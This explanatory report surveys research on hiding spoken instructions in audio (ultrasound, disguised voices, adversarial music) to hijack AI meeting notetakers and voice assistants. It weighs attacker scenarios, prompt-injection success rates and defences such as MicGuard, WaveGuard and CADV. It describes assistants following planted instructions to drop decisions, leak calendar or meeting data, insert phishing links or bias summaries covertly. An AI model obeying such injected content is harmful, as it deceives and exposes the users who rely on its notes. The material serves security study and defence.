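Echo cancellation keeps people on a call from hearing their own voices come back from everyone else's loudspeakers. The software on each computer uses the audio that the call sends to the loudspeaker to estimate the echo, then subtracts that estimate from the microphone signal. It doesn't have the original audio for music played by a separate device in the room, so it can't remove that music as echo, although noise suppression still might.

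Researchers at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Texas showed that some echo gets through anyway. According to SMU's *How secure is video conferencing*, a call participant can send a short sound, let the victim's loudspeaker play it, and analyse the echo that the victim's microphone sends back. The researchers tested Zoom and other popular apps for six months in 12 locations, including homes, offices, vehicles and hotels. They identified the victim's location or type of surroundings with 88% accuracy, using sounds as short as a tenth of a second.

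They found that echoes came back more strongly while the victim was speaking, because the software suppresses sound most heavily from participants who are silent. They also found that everyday sounds such as email notifications could get past echo cancellation. A hidden signal might therefore have a better chance of entering the call when someone nearby is talking, although it would then have to compete with that person's voice.

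However, recognising a room takes much less information than conveying a sentence. The researchers used AI to extract a pattern from echoes that the software had severely suppressed, and a tenth of a second is too short for a spoken instruction. An older experiment, *Synesthesia* (2018), has the same limitation. It detected the faint noise of a computer screen through a webcam microphone and a Google Hangouts call, and the noise revealed something about what the screen was showing. Both studies show that real calls transmit sounds users would not expect, but neither tested whether hidden words or computed changes come through intact.

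### People talking over the music

Soft background music is quieter than the people speaking over it, which is a serious problem for any signal hidden in the music. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* tested doctored clips with added noise. Noise 20 dB below the clip did not weaken the attack on Phi-4-Multimodal, but noise only 10 dB below it clearly weakened the attacks on two Qwen models. In a meeting, speech might be 10 dB louder than the music, which would make the interference 20 dB stronger, relative to the music, than in the harsher of those tests. Speech also differs from steady noise because it contains words that the model is trying to recognise.

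In the July 2026 study *Piggybacking on Perception*, which centers on competing speech, Liu and colleagues mixed disguised spoken instructions into users' requests to AI agents. The added sound is a voice, unlike a change hidden in music.

The researchers used synthetic voices to generate 2,160 attack recordings for eight kinds of task, including banking and controlling a smart home. They made the added voice louder and more even, and opened each instruction with a phrase that made it sound like the agent's next task. Average success ranged from 20% to 61% depending on the phrase. Another language model helped judge whose instruction each of the 11 models had followed.

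The table gives the averages across the 11 models. Without an attack, the models completed 76% of the users' requests.

| How the researchers disguised the voice | Followed the attacker | Completed the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier wave, as in DolphinAttack | 82% | 12% |
| Pulses | 76% | 18% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 17% |
| High frequency | 71% | 34% |
| Dialect | 56% | 28% |
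| Noise-like texture | 49% | 18% |
| Altered speed | 42% | 27% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33% | 33% |
| Inverted frequencies | 8% | 42% |
| Whispering | 6% | 23% |

The overall average was 49%, compared with 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Failed attacks also did damage. Whispered instructions almost never took control, but the models completed only 23% of the users' requests when these were present. In a meeting, the same interference could garble a colleague's words in the notes without adding the attacker's sentence.

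Google and OpenAI have released newer models since the study. These could be more vulnerable to disguised speech if they are better at recognizing it, though better training could also help them ignore it, so the 2026 percentages are a poor guide to how they would behave.

### Was the ultrasound real?

Liu and colleagues generated the benchmark recordings digitally, including the ultrasonic ones, and mixed them with the users' speech in software, so the 82% for the ultrasonic method does not show that ultrasound would work that often in a room. They give the formula for putting a voice on a carrier wave above 20 kHz but describe no step in which a real or simulated microphone turns it back into audible speech.

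A model that works with 16,000 samples per second could not have received a 20 kHz signal. Yet the models followed these instructions more often than any others and usually failed to complete the user's request, so they must have received a clear voice. The paper does not explain how. The 82% is best read as a measure of what models do once they have received a second voice. The 71% for the high-frequency method, which the researchers also class as inaudible, raises the same problem.

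In their tests with people, they used a real ultrasonic loudspeaker driven by a signal generator and an amplifier. Those tests were much smaller, but they are better evidence about inaudible attacks.

### Distance, angle and overlap

In physical tests, all the attacks tended to weaken with distance, and the inaudible ones weakened most. Foreign-language speech worked from further away. Liu and colleagues tried it on three more models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and it worked in 10 of the 12 combinations. One model did not follow the instruction at 3 metres but did at 4 and 5, so some of these results may be due to chance. The researchers present them as individual cases, not as reliable rates.

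The direction of the loudspeaker also mattered. At half a metre, the average success rate across all ten methods fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was turned at a right angle, though some combinations of model and method still worked about half the time.

Direction mattered much less in an earlier experiment. Xia and colleagues placed two phones 25 cm apart and recorded at least 95% success in every direction they tried. They used one kind of near-ultrasound signal, while Liu and colleagues averaged ten methods, some of them weak even in ideal conditions. A signal that barely works from the front can fail if it reaches the microphone slightly weaker from another angle.

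Liu and colleagues grouped 22,000 model runs by how much of the user's speech the added voice covered. The attack's success rate stayed level or rose as the overlap increased, so an attacker doesn't need to wait for a pause. But when the added voice covered more than three-quarters of the user's speech, the models often completed fewer than 20% of the users' requests. A similar overlap in a meeting could replace much of a colleague's sentence in the transcript, and the colleague might notice when reading the notes.

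### The test on a phone

Liu and colleagues also attacked a Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate apps. They recruited 20 volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40, with normal hearing. Each volunteer asked the assistant to check the weather and plan a route, while the researchers added other commands without telling the volunteers when or how. Each volunteer completed 30 trials, ten for each of the three broad types of attack. The sessions took place indoors and outdoors.

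The inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the command in about 60% of trials, and few volunteers noticed anything. Distorted sounds such as pulses also worked well, but people often noticed them. When the command was in a dialect or foreign language, volunteers tended to notice a voice without understanding the command. That disguise would be riskier in a meeting, where one colleague who understood the language could recognize the command.

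In a separate demonstration, an inaudible command made the phone share the user's live location and text the attacker the link. The paper's text describes a noisy office, but its illustration depicts a quiet one, so the demonstration is weak evidence about how much noise the attack can withstand.

This is still the strongest evidence that a hidden voice can compete with a live speaker on a real product. The volunteers' failure to notice is more convincing because they were using the assistant normally, not comparing sound clips. But there were only 20 of them, all from the researchers' own laboratory, and the attack needed specialised equipment near the phone.

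The assistant was also waiting for a command from one person. A notetaker is meant to write down what several people say, so it might well record the hidden voice as another participant's contribution without acting on it.

### How far anyone has taken the attack

Researchers have come closest to a complete attack by using doctored audio files. Chen and colleagues used them to get unrequested tool calls from commercial models, but did not test a finished product that accepts meeting recordings.

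*Sirens' Whisper* covers almost every step of an attack using sound played in a room, from a consumer loudspeaker through a commercial transcription service to a language model's response. The attack also worked on models that take in sound directly. It remains untested on a notetaker in a room where the people talking are closer to the microphone than the attacker's loudspeaker is.

The evidence is weakest for doctored music shared into a live call, the scenario that attracted the news coverage. Roh and colleagues tested compression on its own, using files, and their attack involved no loudspeaker, microphone or call platform. The SMU team used real calls but sent no instructions over them. The NUIT researchers' videos show attacks during Zoom meetings, but the target was a voice assistant on a nearby phone. None of these studies gives a success rate for an instruction hidden in music and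 sent to a notetaker through Zoom, Teams or Google Meet.

None of the work discussed here demonstrates a complete attack on a named notetaker, in which an instruction hidden in music causes a false entry or unwanted action in the finished notes. GhostPrefix came closest, because the errors it caused reached AI note-taking software, but it used short noise-like bursts instead of music.

Multiplying the published percentages would not give a reliable estimate of the chance of a complete attack, because each comes from a different signal, model and set-up. An attack that survives each step separately may not survive them together. In the iPhone recordings, the attack could survive being recorded or being filtered, but not both.

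## What could an attacker gain through a notetaker?

An attacker could use a notetaker to falsify the record of a meeting, show a malicious link to people who read the notes, or send private data outside the company. The harm depends mostly on what the notetaker can do after it writes the summary, but also on who the attacker is and how close they can get to the meeting.

### Who might attack

A meeting participant is in the strongest position to attack. They can share audio straight into the call, turn off noise suppression at their end and often see which notetaker has joined. They know the agenda, so they can invent a decision that fits the discussion. If the tool sends its notes to everyone, the attacker also finds out whether the attack worked.

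An outsider can supply media that someone else plays, such as a product video or a track from a music library. They control only the file and don't know when it will be played or which notetaker will be running, so the instruction has to suit almost any meeting and the computed change has to work on an unknown model. They won't see the notes unless the attack makes the notetaker send something out. Their advantage is that one file could reach thousands of meetings.

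An attacker near the room, such as a visitor in the next office, could use ultrasound. They don't need to know much about the model, because the microphone turns the signal into ordinary speech. But they must get a loudspeaker within a few metres of a particular microphone at the right time, or plant a device there beforehand.

A security flaw in a notetaker can sometimes let an outsider join a meeting. *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) describes a database error at tl;dv, a notetaker with more than two million users. Anyone with a free account could list all 181,874 meetings on the platform. At any moment, about 1,000 of them were calls in progress with working joining codes. The security researcher who found the error joined two calls uninvited, one with more than 150 participants. The error did not expose recordings or transcripts, but an attacker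 in one of those calls could have listened to everything and played any sound.

According to ABC News, the data at stake can include confidential personnel information, corporate strategies and trade secrets. Its article quotes a lawyer who fears that a conversation with a client could lose its legal protection if a notetaker shares it. It also mentions voiceprints, which are profiles of a person's voice that can give access to bank accounts. A hidden instruction is unlikely to be able to extract a voiceprint from a two-stage notetaker, because the notetaker's language model receives only text.

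### One meeting, three notetakers

Suppose a manufacturer's buying team holds a video call with a supplier, who plays a two-minute product video with music. The team decides to delay a large order until safety tests finish on 14 May. After the supplier leaves, the team stays on the call to discuss the highest price it would pay. Suppose also that someone hid an instruction in the music, and that the notetaker's language model received and followed it. Nobody has demonstrated that whole sequence, so the example illustrates the possible damage, not its likelihood.

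| Harm | Writes a private summary | Sends notes and tasks to everyone | Can search files, read calendars and send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing decision | One person reads it | Everyone reads it, including people who were absent | The tool may also act on it |
| Malicious link | Reaches one person | Reaches everyone, in a document they trust | Can also reach outside contacts |
| Private data sent out | Only through a link or image in the notes | The price discussion, if the supplier receives the notes | Files, calendars and other meetings |

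In the private summary, the attacker could add a line saying that the team approved the order, or leave out the tests. The manager who reads it was at the meeting and would probably notice a false approval the same day. A missing deadline is easier to overlook because there is no wrong statement to object to. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on an email assistant. A planted instruction made the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from an otherwise normal summary.

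Even a private summary can leak data if the app loads external images when displaying it. A model can write a link to an image on the attacker's server and put private text into the image's address. When the app loads the image, it sends that text to the server without the user clicking anything. *Granola AI Security Risks and Remediations* (2026), by the security firm PromptArmor, lists this as a danger for Granola, along with links to phishing sites, and names meeting content as one possible source of planted instructions. Granola's desktop app removed such images, but its mobile app did not. PromptArmor rated the flaw as hard to exploit at the time because the affected part of the mobile app mostly handled trusted data. Granola promised to fix it in the following weeks.

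The second notetaker would send the false approval to the whole team and perhaps to the supplier, who could cite it as the agreed record. Automatic sharing is a normal product feature. According to the NZ Herald, Otter users can choose to share notes with all guests on a calendar event. Like Bilzerian, the supplier might also receive a record of what the team said after the supplier left.

Readers would be more likely to trust a link in these notes because they trust the tool. The security firm Permiso reports in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* that text it planted in an email made Microsoft's Copilot add a fake security alert, with a link, to its summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button detected the most obvious version of the attack, while Copilot in Teams was the most likely to include the attacker's text. Permiso argues that people are suspicious of emails but have learned to trust an assistant's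 summary panel. This argument is plausible, though Permiso did not test it on users, and it would apply at least as well to meeting notes that arrive every week from the same tool. Microsoft reproduced the problem and finished patching it in March 2026.

The third notetaker is the most dangerous because an attacker can use it to reach more than what people said in the meeting. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains the risk with Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta", which describes an assistant that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. In the example, the tool could look up the team's budget file and email it to the supplier. Chen and colleagues' calendar test, in which altered audio made models email out private entries, combined the same three elements. Requiring a person to approve each email would stop some of these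 attacks.

PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI* shows how far such access can extend in a real product. A user uploaded a malicious Skill, a type of add-on, and used it to ask ZoomMate for a weekly report on their meetings. The Skill ran code that contacted the attacker's server every few seconds for new commands. This let the attacker take meeting transcripts, messages and data from connected services, while the user received a normal-looking report. The connection could stay open even after the user clicked "stop" and closed Zoom.

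PromptArmor says that an instruction hidden in an email could start the same attack, but the steps it published use the Skill. An attacker using sound would have to get enough exact text through the transcript to make ZoomMate run their code, which would be much harder than adding a false decision. PromptArmor found no software error to report, because ZoomMate's unrestricted internet access appears to be intentional.

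### Would a summarising model obey a transcript?

Some of these harms don't require a model to follow instructions. If the hidden words are a false statement, such as that the team has approved the order, a summariser that works perfectly will report it. The summariser would also have the real conversation to draw on, and might detect a contradiction. A transcript with speaker labels would probably attribute the statement to whoever shared the video, which could make the supplier look dishonest or confused. But software that searches for commands wouldn't flag the statement, because it doesn't contain any.

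To remove a real decision from the notes, add a link or send an email, an attacker does need the model to follow an instruction in the transcript. Early assistants followed such instructions readily. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), researchers uploaded a Wikipedia article about Hillary Clinton containing an instruction to summarise it negatively without mentioning the instruction. The GPT-4 assistant gave a negative summary of the neutral article.

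Newer models often recognise crude attempts. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detection, describes a model that had to summarise meeting notes that also contained instructions to reveal its confidential settings and explain how to bypass safety filters. The model declined and offered to summarise the genuine part. In another case, a model had to translate a short text while keeping a key secret, and it revealed the key after reading a reworded instruction in the text. The two cases differ in both task and wording, so they don't show that summarising is safer than translating. An instruction to omit one deadline would be much harder to notice than a demand for confidential settings.

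The best recent figures come from tests on agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the model took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the model's reply also had to give the user no sign of that action. About 3% of attempts succeeded.

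Companies have since published results for newer models. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser, taken from Anthropic's May 2026 system card (a document on a model's safety tests). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions.

| Model | What the figure measures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Share of competition attempts | 0.5% |
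| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of competition attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without safeguards | Share of attempts in a browser | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Share of attempts in a browser | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Leading models have clearly become harder to hijack with text, although none of those in the table resisted every attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra have the same figure, but Astra's allows the attacker 15 attempts, so Astra resisted far better. In OpenAI's own automated test, the share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with Astra. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

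These rates are only a rough guide to how often attacks on notetakers would succeed. The competitors could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and try again after seeing the model's response, but someone altering music before a meeting can do neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real ones succeed. Hidden words may also be garbled in transcription.

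However, the competition's success rates include every failed draft. An attacker with an account on the same notetaker could test instructions as typed or spoken text, keep the wording that worked and only then hide it in sound. That wording might succeed far more often than the average attempt. The notetaker's vendor may also use an older or cheaper model than those in the table. None of the tests measured how often a model drops or changes a decision when it summarises a meeting. Such an error may be easier to cause than an unrequested email.

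### Spoken instructions to audio-language models

Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, measured how readily audio-language models follow ordinary, audible speech in recordings that users give them. A user typed a question about a short spoken passage from a research abstract. The researchers added a spoken question on the same subject to the recording, and the attack succeeded if it diverted the model from the typed question. They repeated the test with an instruction telling the model to keep to the user's request.

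| Model | Attack success | With protective instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 90% | 68% |
| Salmonn | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 8% | 2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6% | 4% |

The 97% for GPT-4o audio means that the model barely distinguished between its user's question and one in the recording. The added questions were harmless, so the result does not mean that the model would send an email because a voice in a recording told it to. The models that were better at following instructions tended to resist less, but with only five models this could easily be a coincidence. All five are older than the text models in the previous table.

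Phi-4-Multimodal was good at ignoring a stranger's voice, but that gives little reassurance about hidden sound. Chen and colleagues hijacked the same model using computed changes to the audio instead of spoken words.

Hou and colleagues also found that background noises could change a model's answer. A model that heard two people discussing the time before a meeting said the conversation was probably taking place in an office. After the researchers added the sound of a flushing toilet, the model's answer changed to a bathroom. They count this as a successful attack, though a human listener might well have drawn the same conclusion. A sound that changed what a notetaker's summary says people agreed to would be more worrying, but the study did not test this.

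### Cheaper ways to influence the notes

A participant can influence a summary simply by choosing their words. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this "AI summarization optimization", after the tricks websites use to rise in search results. A speaker might label a remark as the key takeaway or an action item, keep it short, repeat it, and make it early in the meeting or when the subject changes. Summaries often have headings such as "Action Items", so a remark that uses the same phrase is more likely to be included.

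Evron and Schneier support this with research showing that summarising models give too much weight to the beginning and end of a text and cannot reliably separate embedded instructions from ordinary content. They report no experiment on a named notetaker, so the size of the effect in a real meeting is unknown. The line between manipulation and helpful speech is also hard to draw, since a colleague who states decisions clearly improves the notes. But the method costs nothing, needs no technical knowledge and breaks no obvious rule. In the example, the supplier could say before leaving that the main outcome was strong interest in an early order.

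Typed chat is another route, because Zoom's summaries can draw on chat messages as well as the transcript. A participant could paste in a precise instruction, including a web address, without the risk of a speech-to-text system mishearing it. An automated audit by the security company Snyk (2026) found a related weakness in an add-on that helps AI agents work with Zoom's video software. Messages from other participants could enter the agent's input as untrusted text. Snyk rated the risk as medium and did not demonstrate an attack.

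An attacker doesn't have to attend the meeting. The security firm Miggo found that an instruction in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini create a new event containing summaries of the victim's private meetings, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Google had fixed this by the time SiliconANGLE published *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* in January 2026. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes another attack, also since fixed, in which researchers could use phone notifications to make Gemini's voice assistant open Zoom and stream the victim's video. Both attacks used ordinary text, and the attacker needed only a way to send the victim a message.

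### Why anyone would hide an instruction in sound

Hidden audio's main advantage for an attacker is that it leaves little evidence. A chat message carries the sender's name, an invitation comes from an account, and everyone hears a spoken remark. Evron and Schneier expect social pressure to discourage people from manipulating the notetaker, but colleagues can only object to something they notice. If they later find an odd line in the notes, they may take it for a transcription error. Even if they trace it to the music, the participant who played the track can say, perhaps truthfully, that they downloaded it and didn't know it contained instructions.

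Sound can also get around controls on text. A company may scan emails and invitations for planted instructions but not the soundtrack of a supplier's video. This advantage is greatest with audio-language models, which leave no transcript to scan. When a phone records a face-to-face meeting, there may be no chat or shared document to tamper with, so sound may be the only thing an outsider can get into the record.

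Most attackers would still have little reason to use hidden audio. A participant who wants to change the notes can speak or type, and an outsider who wants data can send an email, which delivers every character intact. These methods are easier to prepare than an audio signal that must survive compression, noise suppression and people talking. Deniability is worth the effort only to someone the others would otherwise suspect, and that person must also accept that the attack may fail or a colleague may hear it. Hidden audio makes the most sense against a valuable in-person meeting, or in a recording that someone will later upload to an assistant with access to other data.

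### Real incidents

None of the incident reports, security advisories and studies discussed here describes a real attack on a notetaker through hidden sound. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI, and one of its entries can give the impression that such an attack has happened. *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* classes the May 2026 reports as an "AI Incident due to direct harm", although its title describes a demonstration.

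The entry reasons that harm is "realized or highly plausible", which does not distinguish harm that has occurred from harm that plausibly could. It names no victim. Its text is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD says the information does not represent its official views. Anyone counting incidents in the database should therefore not count this one as an attack in the wild.

Notetakers have caused harm without an attacker. The OECD's *AI Meeting Assistants Leak Confidential Business Conversations* (2024) describes a potential deal that collapsed after such tools shared private discussions. Researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the notification flaw in Gemini, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

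Companies do, however, use planted text to influence AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) identified more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that tell an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. These text prompts did not target meeting notes, but a supplier on a sales call could similarly want favourable treatment from a customer's notetaker.

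## Can hidden signals be filtered out or detected?

Researchers have proposed defences for every stage that a hidden signal passes through, from the microphone to the language model. Most work well against the attack they were designed to stop, but less well against other kinds of signal and against attackers who know how the defence works. Some also rely on assumptions that don't hold in a meeting.

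### Ultrasound at the microphone

An ultrasonic attack depends on distortion in the microphone and its amplifier, so the most direct remedy is better hardware. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues suggested that manufacturers could build microphones that suppress ultrasound, or add a module before the low-pass filter that detects a voice carried on ultrasound and cancels the copy at speech frequencies. Neither option helps with the phones and conference microphones people already own. Guenevere Chen of the NUIT project, quoted by UTSA, also says manufacturers would need to fix the flaw.

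Chen advises people to use earphones instead of loudspeakers, because the sound from earphones is too weak to reach a nearby microphone. This would stop a signal sent over a call from reaching a phone on someone's desk, but it would not protect against a loudspeaker the attacker had placed in the room.

Existing devices need a software check, which can use only the evidence left in the recording. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes one such trace. A low-pass filter weakens sounds gradually above its cut-off frequency, so some of a loud carrier wave can get through, and aliasing can turn it into a lower tone. If a device takes 48,000 samples per second, a 32 kHz carrier wave appears as a steady 16 kHz tone throughout the recording. The researchers found this tone in recordings from an iPhone XR and two recording microphones but not in one from an iPhone 6s, so a recording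 without the tone may still contain an attack.

For those recordings, MicGuard measures how disordered the sound's spectrum is, because circuits designed for audible sound handle ultrasound badly and add stray frequencies. The software learns what normal recordings look like from public speech collections and flags anything that differs, so it needs no examples of attacks. It averaged an AUC of 98% across 16 phones, tablets, recorders and sensors.

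AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a detector separates attacks from harmless recordings. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless recording. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Because AUC summarises performance across all alarm thresholds, a detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold its operator chooses.

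In *Learning Normality is Enough*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a detector called NormDetect in a similar way. On 383,320 samples from 24 devices, it had an average AUC of 99.48% and an equal error rate of 2.23%, meaning that at one threshold it missed 2.23% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless recordings. The two teams disagree about how easily NormDetect would work on a new device. Li and colleagues say it doesn't rely on samples from specific devices, but Liu and colleagues list it as needing data from the device it protects.

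These detectors may do worse against newer attacks. MicGuard's tests used carrier waves at 25, 32 and 40 kHz, while *Sirens' Whisper* later used 17 to 22 kHz and corrected for distortion in advance, which could make the recording look more normal. Conversation also makes detection harder. MicGuard's average AUC fell to as low as 95.9% when recorded speech was played in the background.

The NUIT researchers designed a near-ultrasound detector that compares two parts of the same recording. If a voice below 8 kHz came from a near-ultrasound signal, squaring the high-frequency part of the recording should give a similar waveform. The detector made no mistakes on 300 recordings from one iPhone XR at close range.

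However, this kind of detector only works if the device keeps the high frequencies. Of the three devices tested for *Sirens' Whisper*, only the Redmi Note 12 did, so the researchers concluded that such detectors are unreliable on consumer devices.

A notetaker service has the same difficulty if it receives audio at 16,000 samples per second. A check that needs frequencies above 8 kHz would have to run earlier, on the recording device or in the call software. MicGuard's measure of disorder may depend less on high frequencies, because its AUC was only slightly lower with a simple sensor that recorded up to about 5 kHz.

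Another approach is to check whether a voice comes from a living person or a loudspeaker. *Void*, a detector presented in 2020, had an equal error rate of 0.3% on its developers' own recordings and 11.6% on a public collection made with a wider range of devices. This method would also flag remote colleagues whose voices come from a loudspeaker in a conference room.

### Distorting the sound on purpose

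An adversarial perturbation at audible frequencies leaves no ultrasound to detect, but many early ones were fragile. A slight disturbance could destroy the hidden sentence while leaving ordinary speech intelligible. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used this difference to detect attacks. Their software transcribes a recording x, distorts it slightly, transcribes it again and raises an alarm if

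d(C(x), C(g(x))) > threshold

Here g is the distortion, C(x) is the transcript of x, and d measures how many letters differ between the two transcripts. In one example, the system transcribed an altered clip as a command to visit a malicious website. After a slight distortion, it transcribed almost exactly what the speaker had said.

Hussain and colleagues tried five kinds of distortion. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, rounding each sample to a coarser value (quantisation), and weakening very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the recording from a compact description of its sound. One uses a Mel spectrogram, which records the loudness in frequency bands spaced roughly the way human hearing separates them. The other uses linear predictive coding, which models speech as a sound source passing through a filter that imitates the vocal tract.

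The AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every combination of distortion and attack. The four attacks included the version by Qin and colleagues designed to survive room echo. A universal attack that only garbled the transcript was the hardest to detect, because distorting the clip changed its transcript less than it did when the attacker had planted a completely different sentence.

None of those attackers knew about WaveGuard. An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack to get around it. An earlier detector transcribed the start of a recording on its own and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. Its designers tested it against adaptive attackers, but other researchers later designed an attack that fooled it every time.

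Hussain and colleagues therefore attacked their own defence, with full knowledge of both the detector and the speech-to-text system. In simplified form, their search minimised

|δ|² + ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, δ is the change to the recording, t is the target sentence and ℓ measures how far the system is from writing it. The last term makes the system write the sentence even after the distortion, so the two transcripts match. The table shows the results on DeepSpeech, with the level given as the peak of the change relative to the peak of the speech. Without a defence, this level averaged −45 dB.

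| Distortion | AUC, attacker unaware of the defence | AUC, adaptive attacker | Level of the adaptive attacker's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.00 | 0.31 | −33 dB |
| Quantisation | 0.99 | 0.11 | −37 dB |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | −44 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | −29 dB |
| Mel spectrogram, louder change allowed | – | 0.48 | −15 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.94 | −29 dB |
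| Linear predictive coding, louder change allowed | – | 0.21 | −17 dB |

The simple distortions failed completely. Their AUCs fell below 0.5, which means the attacked clips looked more stable than ordinary speech. The two methods that rebuild the sound worked until the attacker made the change to the audio 27 to 30 times as large as an undefended system would require. People can hear a change that large, though they may not find it suspicious.

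WaveGuard would also be harder to use in a meeting than in these tests, which used short clips, mostly of one person speaking. When people interrupt each other or sit far from the microphone, a slight distortion may change the transcript even without an attack. The operator would then have to raise the threshold and miss more attacks, or accept more false alarms.

### Ignoring what people can't hear

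Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, did not try to detect attacks. They modified the speech-to-text system Kaldi so that an attacker would have to make audible changes. Before transcription, their software removes everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz and all sound that masking would hide from a listener. At each moment n and frequency k, it keeps the sound S only if

S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

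H is the level below which people can't hear the sound, and Φ is a safety margin in decibels. The researchers then trained Kaldi on speech filtered this way so that it learned not to rely on the removed parts. With no margin, the word error rate on ordinary speech rose only from 5.90% to 6.10%.

In one test, an adaptive attacker with complete access to the system tried to hide one sentence in 50 speech clips and 50 music clips. The table shows how many attempts succeeded and the average signal-to-noise ratio of the successful ones. A negative ratio means the change has more energy than the original sound.

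| Version of Kaldi | Speech: successes | Speech: ratio | Music: successes | Music: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50 | 5.8 dB | 45 | 23.3 dB |
| Filtered, no margin | 50 | 3.4 dB | 50 | 26.4 dB |
| Filtered, 6 dB margin | 46 | −4.7 dB | 45 | 16.0 dB |
| Filtered, 12 dB margin | 2 | −15.6 dB | 3 | 1.9 dB |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that their defence forced attackers to add 24 dB more noise to speech. That figure compares attacks on the defended system at a 12 dB margin with masking-based attacks on the unmodified system. It rests on only two successful clips. The other 48 of the 50 attempts failed at that margin, which is the stronger result. At 14 dB, none of the attempts on speech succeeded, but the word error rate on ordinary speech rose to 7.83%. A notetaker company would have to accept about a third more transcription errors in every meeting to get that protection.

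The smaller margins did little to stop attacks through music. With a 6 dB margin, the attacker succeeded as often as against the unmodified system. The attacker's change to the audio was still 16 dB quieter than the music, but the researchers warn that such ratios understate how noticeable the changes are in music, because its loudness varies more.

They also asked 355 people to rate the sound quality of original and altered clips. The ratings showed that listeners could easily hear the changes needed to attack the modified system. But the participants had the original clip for comparison and were judging quality, so the test does not show that people in a meeting would suspect an attack. The filtering would do little against a voice recovered from ultrasound, because that voice is in the frequency range the system has to keep.

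### Why WaveGuard barely detected AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tested WaveGuard on audio they had altered with AudioHijack, using four of WaveGuard's distortions: quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. Detection with each distortion had an AUC below 0.6, little better than guessing, even though the altered clips had not been designed to evade the detector.

The researchers think the distortions failed to remove AudioHijack's changes. Early attacks usually added faint noise, which rounding or filtering can erase. AudioHijack instead reshapes the existing sound so that the change resembles echo. A filter can't easily remove that change without removing some of the music.

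The test also differed from the original WaveGuard in how it compared answers. An audio-language model can word the same answer differently each time, so comparing two answers letter by letter is of little use. Chen and colleagues instead compared the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. They suspect that logits are too unstable to be a good signal, so this change may partly explain the poor result.

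They also reported no test of the Mel spectrogram method, which had resisted Hussain and colleagues' adaptive attacker slightly better than linear predictive coding had. The experiment shows that developers can't simply transfer WaveGuard to an audio-language model, but it doesn't rule out every defence that rebuilds the sound.

### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues, whose *Piggybacking on Perception* tested spoken commands hidden under a user's speech, also developed a defence called CADV (2026). It assumes that the loudest voice belongs to the user and treats a second voice as suspicious. It works in three steps:

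1. A neural network splits the recording into a main track and a second track. If the second track is too quiet, the system ignores it.
2. Another network turns each voice into a list of numbers that represents how the speaker sounds. If the lists are similar enough, the system assumes that both tracks come from the same person.
3. A speech-to-text system transcribes the second track. The system ignores laughter, interjections and very short phrases.

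The system blocks the recording only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. It doesn't need samples of the user's voice in advance. The table shows how often seven of the ten attacks succeeded with and without CADV. The other three, including whispering, succeeded less than 3% of the time with CADV.

| Disguise | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
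|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 71% | 2% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% | 6% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Altered speed | 42% | 20% |
| Pulses | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Ultrasonic carrier wave, as in DolphinAttack | 82% | 34% |

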